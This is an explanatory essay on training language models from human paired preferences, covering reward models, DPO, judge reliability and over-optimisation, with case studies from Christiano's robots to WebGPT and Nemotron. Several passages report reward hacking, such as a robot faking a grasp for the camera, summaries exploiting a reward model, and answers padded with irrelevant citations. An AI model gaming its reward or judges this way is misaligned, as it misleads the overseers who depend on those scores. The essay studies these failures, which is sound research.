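# Choosing the better of two AI answers: human preference as a training signal, and whether expert choice tracks correctness

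## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, on people's choices between answers. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people would choose and gives any answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Developers also use paired choices to test models, ranking one above another if people pick its answers most of the time.

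A choice between two answers records which one the judge preferred, for whatever reason. An answer is correct if it agrees with a standard that does not depend on the judge, such as an answer key or a full set of tests for a computer program. Developers who train on preferences and hope for correct answers need judges to prefer correct answers, which happens only under certain conditions.

### From the question to the choice

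*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) presents a public set of 7,118 paired choices. The instructions for its judges include the question "When it is 1pm in San Francisco, what time is it in Singapore?" The right answer is 5 a.m. the next day, or 4 a.m. while California is on daylight saving time.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word and draws from those probabilities, so asking it the same question twice often produces two different answers. Suppose it is winter, and the first answer is "5 a.m. the next day" and the second is "8 p.m." This is a deciding pair, meaning that one answer is correct and the other is not.

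Wang and colleagues hired the data company Scale AI to show each pair of answers to three to five judges. Each judge first rated the two answers separately, on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The judge then gave a preference on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and explained it in their own words. Wang and colleagues left zero off the scale to stop judges from staying neutral and to make them look harder at small differences. Judges could avoid choosing only by marking both answers as invalid.

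The guidelines also rank the grounds for a preference, with following the instructions in the question first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Judges who were unsure of a fact had to search the internet. If one answer is correct and the other is wrong, the right mark is "much better", so a careful judge gives the Singapore pair a −3. But a judge could also give "much better" for a major difference in readability. Most reward models train on the number alone, which does not distinguish between these two cases.

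The judges' raw marks were fairly noisy, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar marks for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. They also dropped the 22% of samples whose average mark rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing disagreements increases measured agreement. The discarded pairs may also include many where the correct answer was hard to spot, and those are the pairs of most interest.

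### Why people compare instead of scoring

Asking for comparisons is much older than language models. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone noted in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that a person comparing the same two things on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. He used this inconsistency to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. Two specimens lie close together on his scale if one beats the other in 55% of judgements, and far apart if it wins 99% of the time. Like the HelpSteer2 form, his basic method allowed no "equal" verdicts.

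Judges who compare two answers don't have to agree on what a 3 out of 5 means. Comparisons also pick up differences that ratings miss. Wang and colleagues found that judges consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs where both answers had received the same helpfulness rating.

The resulting scale measures perceived quality, though. Looking back on this work in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called its unit of measurement "frankly subjective". One can check that such a scale is consistent with itself, but that does not show whether it matches the facts. Thurstone also thought it was safe to pool a group's judgements as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen.

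### Fitting the reward model

Training needs a number, and a choice is only a win and a loss. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(rB − rA))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and each answer has a 50% chance. When A scores one point higher than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and A's chance is 1/1.37, or 73%.

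Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how the scores usually come about. The reward model often starts as a copy of the language model, with one extra layer that outputs a single number for a question and an answer. Fitting means adjusting this copy to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible on average over all the recorded choices:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

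The loss uses the natural logarithm, so it is almost zero for a confident correct prediction of the judge's choice and large for a confident wrong one.

| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted chance of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Suppose the reward model, before fitting, gives "5 a.m. the next day" a score of 0.2 and "8 p.m." a score of 1.2. The judge chose 5 a.m., so the gap is −1 and the loss is 1.31. The next adjustment pushes the first score up and the second down. The size of the push is one minus the predicted chance of the judge's choice, which here is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Once 5 a.m. scores one point higher than 8 p.m., the push is only 0.27. The best-fitting gap depends on how judges split. If 100 judges compared the pair and 73 picked 5 a.m., it would be log(73/27), almost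 exactly 1.

The chances and the losses depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both Singapore scores changes neither. No particular score therefore means "correct", and the best of several bad answers to one question can score as high as the best of several good answers to another.

The plain formula also leaves out how strong a preference was. Wang and colleagues tried multiplying the loss by how strongly the judge preferred the answer, so that a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better". On RewardBench, 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known, this version scored 92.7 and the plain one scored 91.5.

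In the same test's reasoning category, each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect answer to a maths or coding problem. The plain Bradley-Terry reward model picked the correct answer 97.9% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the language model that Wang and colleagues started from, scored 86.0% as a judge without the extra fitting. So training on everyday human choices did help the model identify correct answers to problems of this kind. Presumably the language model already had much of the knowledge it needed, and the training improved its use of that knowledge.

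### Training the language model on the score

Once the reward model is trained, it replaces the human judges. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the language model answers "5 a.m. the next day" and the score is high, it becomes more likely to answer that way again, including on related questions about other cities.

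Developers usually add a restraint. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues set out, the language model maximises

average score − β × distance from the starting model

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. The restraint keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Without enough of it, training can run into over-optimisation, where the score goes on rising while the quality it stands for falls.

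The value of β strongly affects how a divided vote carries over to the trained model. At the exact optimum, the odds between two answers equal their starting odds multiplied by exp(score gap / β). Suppose the language model initially gave the two Singapore answers equal probability, and the reward model scores 5 a.m. one point higher than 8 p.m. With β at 1, the trained model gives 5 a.m. over 8 p.m. 73% of the time, the same split as among the judges. With β at 0.1, the odds become exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1. This nearly eliminates the answer preferred by a quarter of the judges, which is desirable if the majority was right.

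Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the optimum to give the score implied by a trained model and its starting point. An answer's implied score is β × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the question. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so the extra term cancels. This leaves the same loss as before, with the language model's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores. The loss starts at 0.69, because the model has not yet changed, and falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. DPO doesn't use reinforcement learning or need fresh answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters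 (the adjustable numbers inside a model), it matched or beat the older procedure on summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO makes the same assumption about human choices, so a judge who picks the wrong answer harms training in the same way.

### What has to hold for the chosen answer to be the correct one

None of the steps above measures whether an answer is correct. The only link to correctness is the assumption that answers people choose more often are more likely to be correct, and this assumption consists of three conditions.

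The judge has to be able to tell which answer is right. Checking an answer to the Singapore question takes a minute with a search engine, but checking a proof, a diagnosis or a long program may take hours, or expertise the judge doesn't have.

The judge also has to care more about correctness than about any other difference between the two answers, and even the HelpSteer2 guidelines rank it second. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the judges' written reasons for their choices. In about 61% of them, the judges discussed correctness or completeness, and in 38% they discussed how well written the answers were. They mentioned style, such as friendliness or humour, in only 5.9%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked. That seems plausible, but people don't always know what swayed them, and a judge who fell for a confident tone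 probably wouldn't give that as the reason.

Lastly, the judges have to make their mistakes independently of one another, because shared mistakes don't cancel out over many choices. Three judges who all forget about daylight saving time will all mark "4 a.m." as wrong in July. A milder shared bias may explain why the second answer won 41.6% of the time in the HelpSteer2 data and the first only 36.5%. Judges may favor whichever answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. If judges do favor the last answer, hiring more of them and showing them the answers in the same order would not reduce the bias.

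Even a perfect judge's choice carries information about correctness only when the two answers differ in correctness. The guidelines use the Singapore question, with two wrong answers, 8 p.m. and 10 p.m., to show judges when to mark neither as valid. Wang and colleagues discarded such marks. On a form without that option, judges have to pick a winner, and the loss treats it like any other. If judges prefer 10 p.m., the reward model learns that 10 p.m. is the better answer. The option helps only when the judge notices that both answers are wrong.

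The share of deciding pairs, in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong, depends on how often the model is right. If it answers a certain kind of question correctly half the time, and the two answers are drawn independently, then half of all pairs are deciding pairs, a quarter have two correct answers and a quarter have two wrong ones. At 90% accuracy, only 18% are deciding pairs and 81% have two correct answers. At 10% accuracy, 18% are still deciding pairs, but 81% have two wrong answers. So for questions that are very easy or very hard for a model, most choices depend on something other than whether the answer is right.

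### When polish outweighs correctness

A small calculation shows how a judge who does value correctness can still pick the wrong answer. Suppose the chance of choosing answer A over answer B is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), of

x = 1.0 × correctness difference + 0.8 × polish difference

The correctness difference is 1 when A is correct and B is wrong. Polish stands for everything that makes an answer pleasant to read, on a scale of a few points. The weights are made up, but they describe a judge who values correctness more than one point of polish.

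| Polish of the correct answer compared with the wrong one | x | Chance that the judge picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.0 | 73% |
| 1 point lower | 0.2 | 55% |
| 2 points lower | −0.6 | 35% |
| 3 points lower | −1.4 | 20% |

When two answers are equally polished, the correct one usually wins. It wins half the time if it is 1.25 points less polished than the incorrect one, and only 35% of the time if it is two points less polished. Collecting more choices from judges like this one would not help, because a reward model fitted to them would only estimate the 0.8 weight on polish more precisely. Getting the judges to put more weight on correctness would help, since at a weight of 2.0 the correct answer wins 60% of the time even when it is two points less polished.

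The same judge can look reliable on average. Suppose polish is unrelated to correctness, so the correct answer is two points more polished in half of the pairs and two points less polished in the other half. The correct answer wins 93% of the first half and 35% of the second, or about 64% overall. Someone who used these choices to compare two equally polished models would usually rank the more accurate one higher. The judge's preference for polish does more harm in training, because the language model can raise its score through polish alone, and polish may well be easier to learn than correctness. Suppose a reward model has learned the judge's weights exactly, and the starting model is equally likely to give the plain correct answer or the polished wrong one. With β at 0.1, the optimally trained model gives the correct answer about once in 400 tries.

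### What a majority vote does to one pair

An obvious remedy for unreliable judges is to ask several of them and go with the majority. Three judges reach the correct verdict if all three are right or exactly two are. If each is right with chance p, independently of the others, the majority is right with chance

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Majority voting amplifies whatever lean the judges have. If each judge is right 67% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 75% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right 88% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 25%. In the example with two points of polish, where each judge picks the correct answer 35% of the time, a vote of three picks it 29% of the time.

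The formula assumes that judges make their mistakes independently, and this assumption matters as much as the 67%. If three judges always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 67% of the time, the same as a single judge. If they share a single impression on half of the pairs and judge the rest independently, the majority is right about 71% of the time. Agreement between judges can't show whether their mistakes are independent, because judges also agree when they make the same mistake.

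### The signal in 2026

By late 2026, paired choice is one of several training signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it alongside two others, verifiable rewards and rubrics. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance against a known solution, so the reward depends directly on correctness and no judge has to state a preference. With rubrics, a language model marks an answer against a list of written criteria and combines the marks into one number. This works for open-ended tasks, but it depends heavily on the quality of the model doing the marking. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) calls training on these two kinds of reward a standard stage. In one of its runs, training on a set of expert-built software tasks raised an open NVIDIA model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of programming work, from 86.9%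 to 92.1%.

Human preference is still used mainly to train models for conversation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on that model, describes a stage of reinforcement learning that mixes checked rewards with RLHF and sends each sample to whichever scorer fits it. NVIDIA then trained several specialised models and used them as teachers for the final one. The reasoning teacher learned from checked answers and from running code against tests. The alignment teacher, responsible for good chat, learned mainly through RLHF, partly on newly collected human preferences. It handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of teaching and 30% in the second, which was aimed partly at chat quality. This division is sensible, but it means that human choice is used mostly on questions without an answer key, where it is hard to find out whether the judges are picking correct answers.

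Some newer reward models reason in words before giving a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models generalised better than traditional Bradley-Terry models. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), trained on human preference data, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. During training it does this for every pair of answers sampled for a prompt. For the alignment teacher of Nemotron 3.5 Super, each answer is compared with a fixed answer from another company's model, and the reward is the average of separate scores for each rubric, which partly merges paired choice with rubric scoring.

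*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable models increasingly produce answers that these reward models score higher than they deserve, especially when the reward model is smaller or weaker than the model being trained. Having the reward model reason before giving its verdict reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA responded by training a larger reward model on more data, starting from Ultra itself.

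## Two early systems: Reddit summaries and answers with web sources

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, used paired choices to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People watched two video clips at a time, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one that came closer to the goal. They could also mark the clips as equally good or impossible to compare. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task, and they took three to five seconds per choice. A reward model learned to predict the choices, and the robots and game programs trained on the model's scores while people kept judging new clips. The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula, modified to include a 10% chance that a judge picks at random, because people sometimes make mistakes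 even when one clip is far better.

The simulator also computed its own reward for each task, so Christiano and colleagues could check the results independently of the judges. With 700 human choices per task, the robots nearly matched robots trained on the simulator's reward. Christiano and colleagues then replaced the people with a program that always picked the clip with the higher simulator reward. Depending on the robot task, human choices were usually from half as efficient to just as efficient as the program's. On the Atari game Q*bert, the system trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

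The method also worked for goals without a ready-made reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, made in under an hour. OpenAI's blog post on the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

The post also describes a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera. On video this looked like a grasp, so the judges chose it and training reinforced it. More judges would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same camera view. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

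### Teaching people to judge summaries

OpenAI then moved on to text. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers asked judges of summaries only to ensure accuracy. The judges preferred sentences copied straight from the original, so the models learned to copy. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, but it wasn't what the researchers wanted.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with more care over the judges. They used posts from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. They first trained language models with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the posters' summaries.

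Human judges can check a summary fairly easily because everything they need is in the post. The team still put a lot of work into training the judges. It hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour and had them practise on a shared set of comparisons. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept only contractors who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and it later fired the weakest performers. It also answered contractors' questions in a chat room and on video calls.

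For each comparison, the judge first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The judge then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary roughly in order of weight, with accuracy deliberately placed third: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style.

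The published data contains 64,832 comparisons. Most had only one judge, but each judge also worked on a shared set of comparisons, which let the team measure how often judges agreed. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Who is compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Two judges, training data | 72% |
| Judge and researcher, summaries from one early model | 77% |
| Two researchers, the same summaries | 73% |
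| Majority of three judges and a researcher, part of the training data | 77%, up from 72% for one judge |
| Two researchers who had discussed the comparisons | about 95% |

The judges agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so in that sense the training had worked. A rough calculation shows that their mistakes could be mostly independent. Suppose every pair has a better summary, and each person independently picks it with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 72% if p is 83%. A majority of three such judges would agree with an equally skilled researcher 78% of the time, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues observed. This doesn't rule out shared mistakes, which are a real possibility because the researchers had taught the judges what to look for.

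Two judges agreed 71% of the time on pairs of summaries written by the 6.7-billion-parameter model before it was trained on human choices, and 60% of the time (±6 points) on pairs written after. Presumably the trained model's summaries were better and more alike, which gave judges fewer differences to base a choice on. A developer who keeps collecting choices as a model improves may get noisier ones.

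In one comparison, four judges preferred an inaccurate summary and three preferred an accurate one. The post was by a woman whose mother left when she was 14. She wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party was causing trouble. The inaccurate summary said she had doubts about whether to try on dresses, which she had never said, but it also mentioned the bridal party. The accurate one said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which left out most of the post. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair from ten contested ones to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how often judges prefer an inaccurate summary. The four judges were following their instructions, which put the essence of a post above accuracy.

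### Win rates and the correction for length

Judges preferred summaries from the smaller of the two models trained on human preferences to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate people, the figure was 43%. For the larger model trained on preferences, it was about 70%.

Part of this came from length. The judges tended to like longer summaries, and the models learned to write close to the limit of 48 tokens. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the winner from the models that wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. When they set that logarithm to zero, which means equal lengths, the larger model's predicted win rate fell to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over the imitation model of the same size.

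The correction might go too far, because a longer summary has room for more of the post. When judges rated each quality separately, the trained models improved most on coverage. They also improved on accuracy, where the rating guide allowed a summary at most 5 out of 7 if it contained anything not in the post. The judges gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger model's summaries and 23% of the posters' summaries. Training on preferences seems to have improved accuracy on this task, as far as trained judges with the post in front of them could tell.

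The reward model's scores reflected the content of a summary. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But the reward model also favored longer summaries more strongly than the human judges did. The researchers had people make small improvements to existing summaries, then compared other people's choices between the two versions with the reward model's scores. If the improvement made the summary longer, people preferred the improved version 89% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher equally often. If the improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time.

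### Optimising until people like the result less

A model that trains against such a reward model can exploit these errors. To test the extent of this, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of language models against an earlier reward model, each with a weaker restraint than the last on how far it could move from its starting point. Judges compared each model's summaries with the posters' own.

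People liked the summaries more after light optimisation. As optimisation continued, the predicted preference kept rising while the real one fell, until higher-scoring summaries were the ones people liked less. This decline began late enough for the method to be useful. According to OpenAI's blog post on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the best summaries had a predicted reward around the 99th percentile of those written by people.

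In one post, a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics asked if he was too old. A normally trained model summarised the post as a plain sentence asking that question. The over-optimised model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and went on to include a complaint about a "policy" and a plea for help. In its summary of a post about a broken fridge, a landlord also "stubbornly postponees", and several other summaries follow nearly the same template.

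These summaries still give the rough gist of the posts, but no judge would choose them over ordinary ones. The reward model was trained on ordinary summaries, so it hadn't learned to give this strange style a low score. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its starting model, was about 250 for the model that wrote these summaries, compared with 14 and 18 for the project's final models.

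The problem also occurs with rewards that aren't learned. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised summaries for ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts words shared with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward models.

### How over-optimisation scales

Measuring this effect precisely with people would take a very large number of choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these artificial choices. Then they optimised against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

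They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n changes nothing inside the language model, but it still moves the distribution of answers away from the original one, by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

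best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α is how strongly quality rises with optimisation, and β is how strongly it then declines. This β is unrelated to the restraint that is also written β. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

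The table works through the best-of-n formula with α set to 1 and two made-up values of β.

| Answers sampled (n) | d | Gain if β = 0.25 | Gain if β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With the larger β, sampling more than about 148 answers makes the chosen answer worse. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it beyond the end of the table. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimisation before quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the results when they later tested it at n = 60,000.

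Training on more choices also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 choices, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of choices improved the models substantially, but training on the same choices four times had no benefit.

In these experiments, penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping the training early. The penalty kept the model from moving as far but didn't make its answers any better at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

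Gao and colleagues also found that a language model of 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one of 1.2 billion. They tested only those two sizes, and warned that their laws might break down once models became capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model. NVIDIA's experience with Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026 suggests that size does matter, since its larger and more capable models increasingly received scores they didn't deserve.

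Gao and colleagues think quality falls, rather than just levelling off, mainly because the reward model is scoring answers unlike any it trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length far past the point where length helps. Suppose instead that the score were the true quality plus random noise, both following bell curves of equal width. Picking the highest-scoring answers would then partly select for noise, and only half of the gain in score would be real. Quality would still rise, so noise of this kind can't explain the fall.

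If that is the cause, collecting new choices on the model's latest answers should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting a run of reinforcement learning into k stages, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gain. In an earlier experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the choices at the start, and a program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

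Direct preference optimisation, which trains on choices without a separate reward model, also suffers from over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits this family of methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation in that study and may have made it worse. How the effect depends on the number of choices is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number but found no explicit law for it.

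All of these experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. They don't measure the gap between the judge's choice and what is correct, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. In their example of the robot hand, even a flawless reward model would have rewarded the fake grasp, because the judges did.

### Letting judges check sources instead of facts

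A judge's preference is a less reliable guide to correctness on factual questions, since a judge can't check an explanation of inflation or photosynthesis just by reading it. One remedy is to hire specialists in each field. As a cheaper alternative, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer that cited them, so that a judge could check each claim against its source without knowing the subject.

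Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model worked in a text-only browser, where it could search Bing, follow links, scroll and save passages as references. It first learned by imitating about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser to answer questions. Judges then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from most of these comparisons. The best system had 175 billion parameters and used best-of-64 sampling, which means it wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

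The 56 contractors who supplied the examples and comparisons were mostly university graduates, and the five most active did about half the work. A comparison took around ten minutes. In the full procedure, the judge read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well it was supported. The judge then did the same for the second answer. Finally, the judge gave the two answers separate ratings for unsupported information, usefulness and coherence, and chose between them on a five-point scale that allowed ties.

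A claim counted as supported if it was "either backed up by a reliable reference, or common knowledge". The judges didn't have to do their own research. For the final choice, their guidelines ranked whether an answer contained unsupported information first and whether it answered the core question second, followed by additional helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material.

For most of the project, judges had to complete the detailed steps in only a tenth of the comparisons, and training used only their final choice. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other marks, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. Judges agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74%, counting a tie against a clear choice as half an agreement. These rates are almost the same as for the Reddit summaries, although the answers were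 much harder to check.

Judges preferred the best system's answers 56% of the time over answers from people using the same browser. A model that only imitates people would not be expected to pass 50%, so using human preferences seems to have improved the answers. In a direct test, judges preferred best-of-64 answers 68% of the time over single answers from the same imitation model.

Judges preferred the system's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues removed the citations, hired new judges, gave them brief instructions, and asked them to look up any claim that wasn't obvious. The researchers put less weight on this result because facts are hard to check without references, the two kinds of answers differ in style, and many Reddit answers are short and careless.

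These win rates don't measure whether answers are true, so Nakano and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The best system's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 on both measures but worse than people. The second measure matters because a model can be truthful by saying nothing. With one set of instructions, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the new system said that you might cut yourself, while GPT-3 with other instructions said that you would have seven years of bad luck. But the new system sometimes relied on poor sources, and in one answer it said that thinking can make a wish come true.

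The TruthfulQA result is good evidence for the system as a whole but weaker evidence for human choice as a training signal, because the system, unlike GPT-3, could also search the web, had learned from human examples, and used sources that Bing had already filtered. Nakano and colleagues didn't separate these effects on TruthfulQA. They also didn't directly test whether the system invented fewer facts than GPT-3 on the longer questions, because their judges found subtle inventions hard to spot.

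### Do citations convince people even when they are irrelevant?

Checking whether a source supports a claim is easier than checking whether the claim is true, but a supported claim can still be false, and its source can be one of only a few that agree with it. Nakano and colleagues worried that their procedure rewarded models for picking references that judges would find convincing, even if those references didn't fairly represent the evidence. They expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more contested questions. They also thought citations made the answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much.

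They saw early signs of this in the system's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. They took 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and asked the system about each in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. Affirming questions, such as why the government faked the moon landing, tended to produce inaccurate answers more often, though the test was too small for firm conclusions. As a possible remedy, they suggested debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim.

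Later data lets us test part of the worry. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website in spring 2025 where people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks. They then added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to a Bradley-Terry model to see which correlated with winning.

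Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. To test whether citation quality mattered, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to in about 800 conversations. In these votes, irrelevant citations went with almost as large an advantage as supporting ones. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for the number of irrelevant ones. When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, one more unit of either on the study's normalised scale goes with a win rate of about 57%.

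Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Answers with many citations may have other qualities that users like, and the language model that checked the citations may have made mistakes. Still, the votes weren't random, since three expert judges agreed with the users 68% of the time on a sample of 100 votes, excluding ties. Some disagreement was to be expected, because many of the questions had no single correct answer and only the user knew exactly what they wanted.

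The voters were also ordinary users with no obligation to open a source, while the WebGPT judges had training, pay and a procedure for checking claims. Careful judges would probably catch many of the irrelevant citations. Cherry-picked sources are harder to catch because they do support the claim, so a judge who checks only for support has no reason to mark them down. Search Arena shows what a reward model could learn from ordinary users' votes, but it doesn't show that WebGPT's judges were fooled or that any model has learned to pad its answers with sources. If a reward model learned these coefficients, a language model trained against it could raise its score almost as much with an irrelevant link as with a supporting one, and irrelevant links are much easier to find.

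## Specialists choosing between long answers in their own fields

WebGPT's judges didn't know the subjects, so they compared claims with sources. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) instead recruited 13 experts in seven fields through the freelancing site Upwork. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and had worked in it, for example as a teacher. Thirty-five candidates took part in a paid trial, but many didn't qualify or didn't want to continue because the work was so demanding.

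The 140 questions, 20 per field, came from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" and its history forum, AskHistorians. In 75 of the pairs, the experts compared a popular human answer with one from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. In the other 65, people had written both answers, and Reddit users had given one more upvotes. The experts chose the better answer, marked whether the choice was difficult, and explained their choice in a paragraph. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. In fields with two or three experts, each expert judged every pair in that field, which brought the total to 260 judgements.

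### Which answers won

| Field | Experts | Model answer beat human answer | More popular human answer won | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53% | 77% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | 70% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | 60% | – |
| Computing | 1 | 60% | 40% | – |
| History | 3 | 24% | 80% | 0.65 |

Xu and colleagues report that the experts preferred the model's answers 61.8% of the time. That figure weights each field equally, although history supplied 45 of the 145 judgements on these pairs and law only ten. Counting each judgement equally, the experts preferred the model's answer in 78 of the 145, or 54%. As a group they were nearly evenly split, but preferences differed widely between fields.

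Length may explain some of those differences. In economics and law, the typical model answer was longer than the typical human one. In history, the human answers averaged 356 words and the model's about 85. Across the experts' data, always picking the longer answer would have matched their choice 68% of the time. Longer answers usually cover more of the question, so the experts may have been choosing for coverage rather than length itself.

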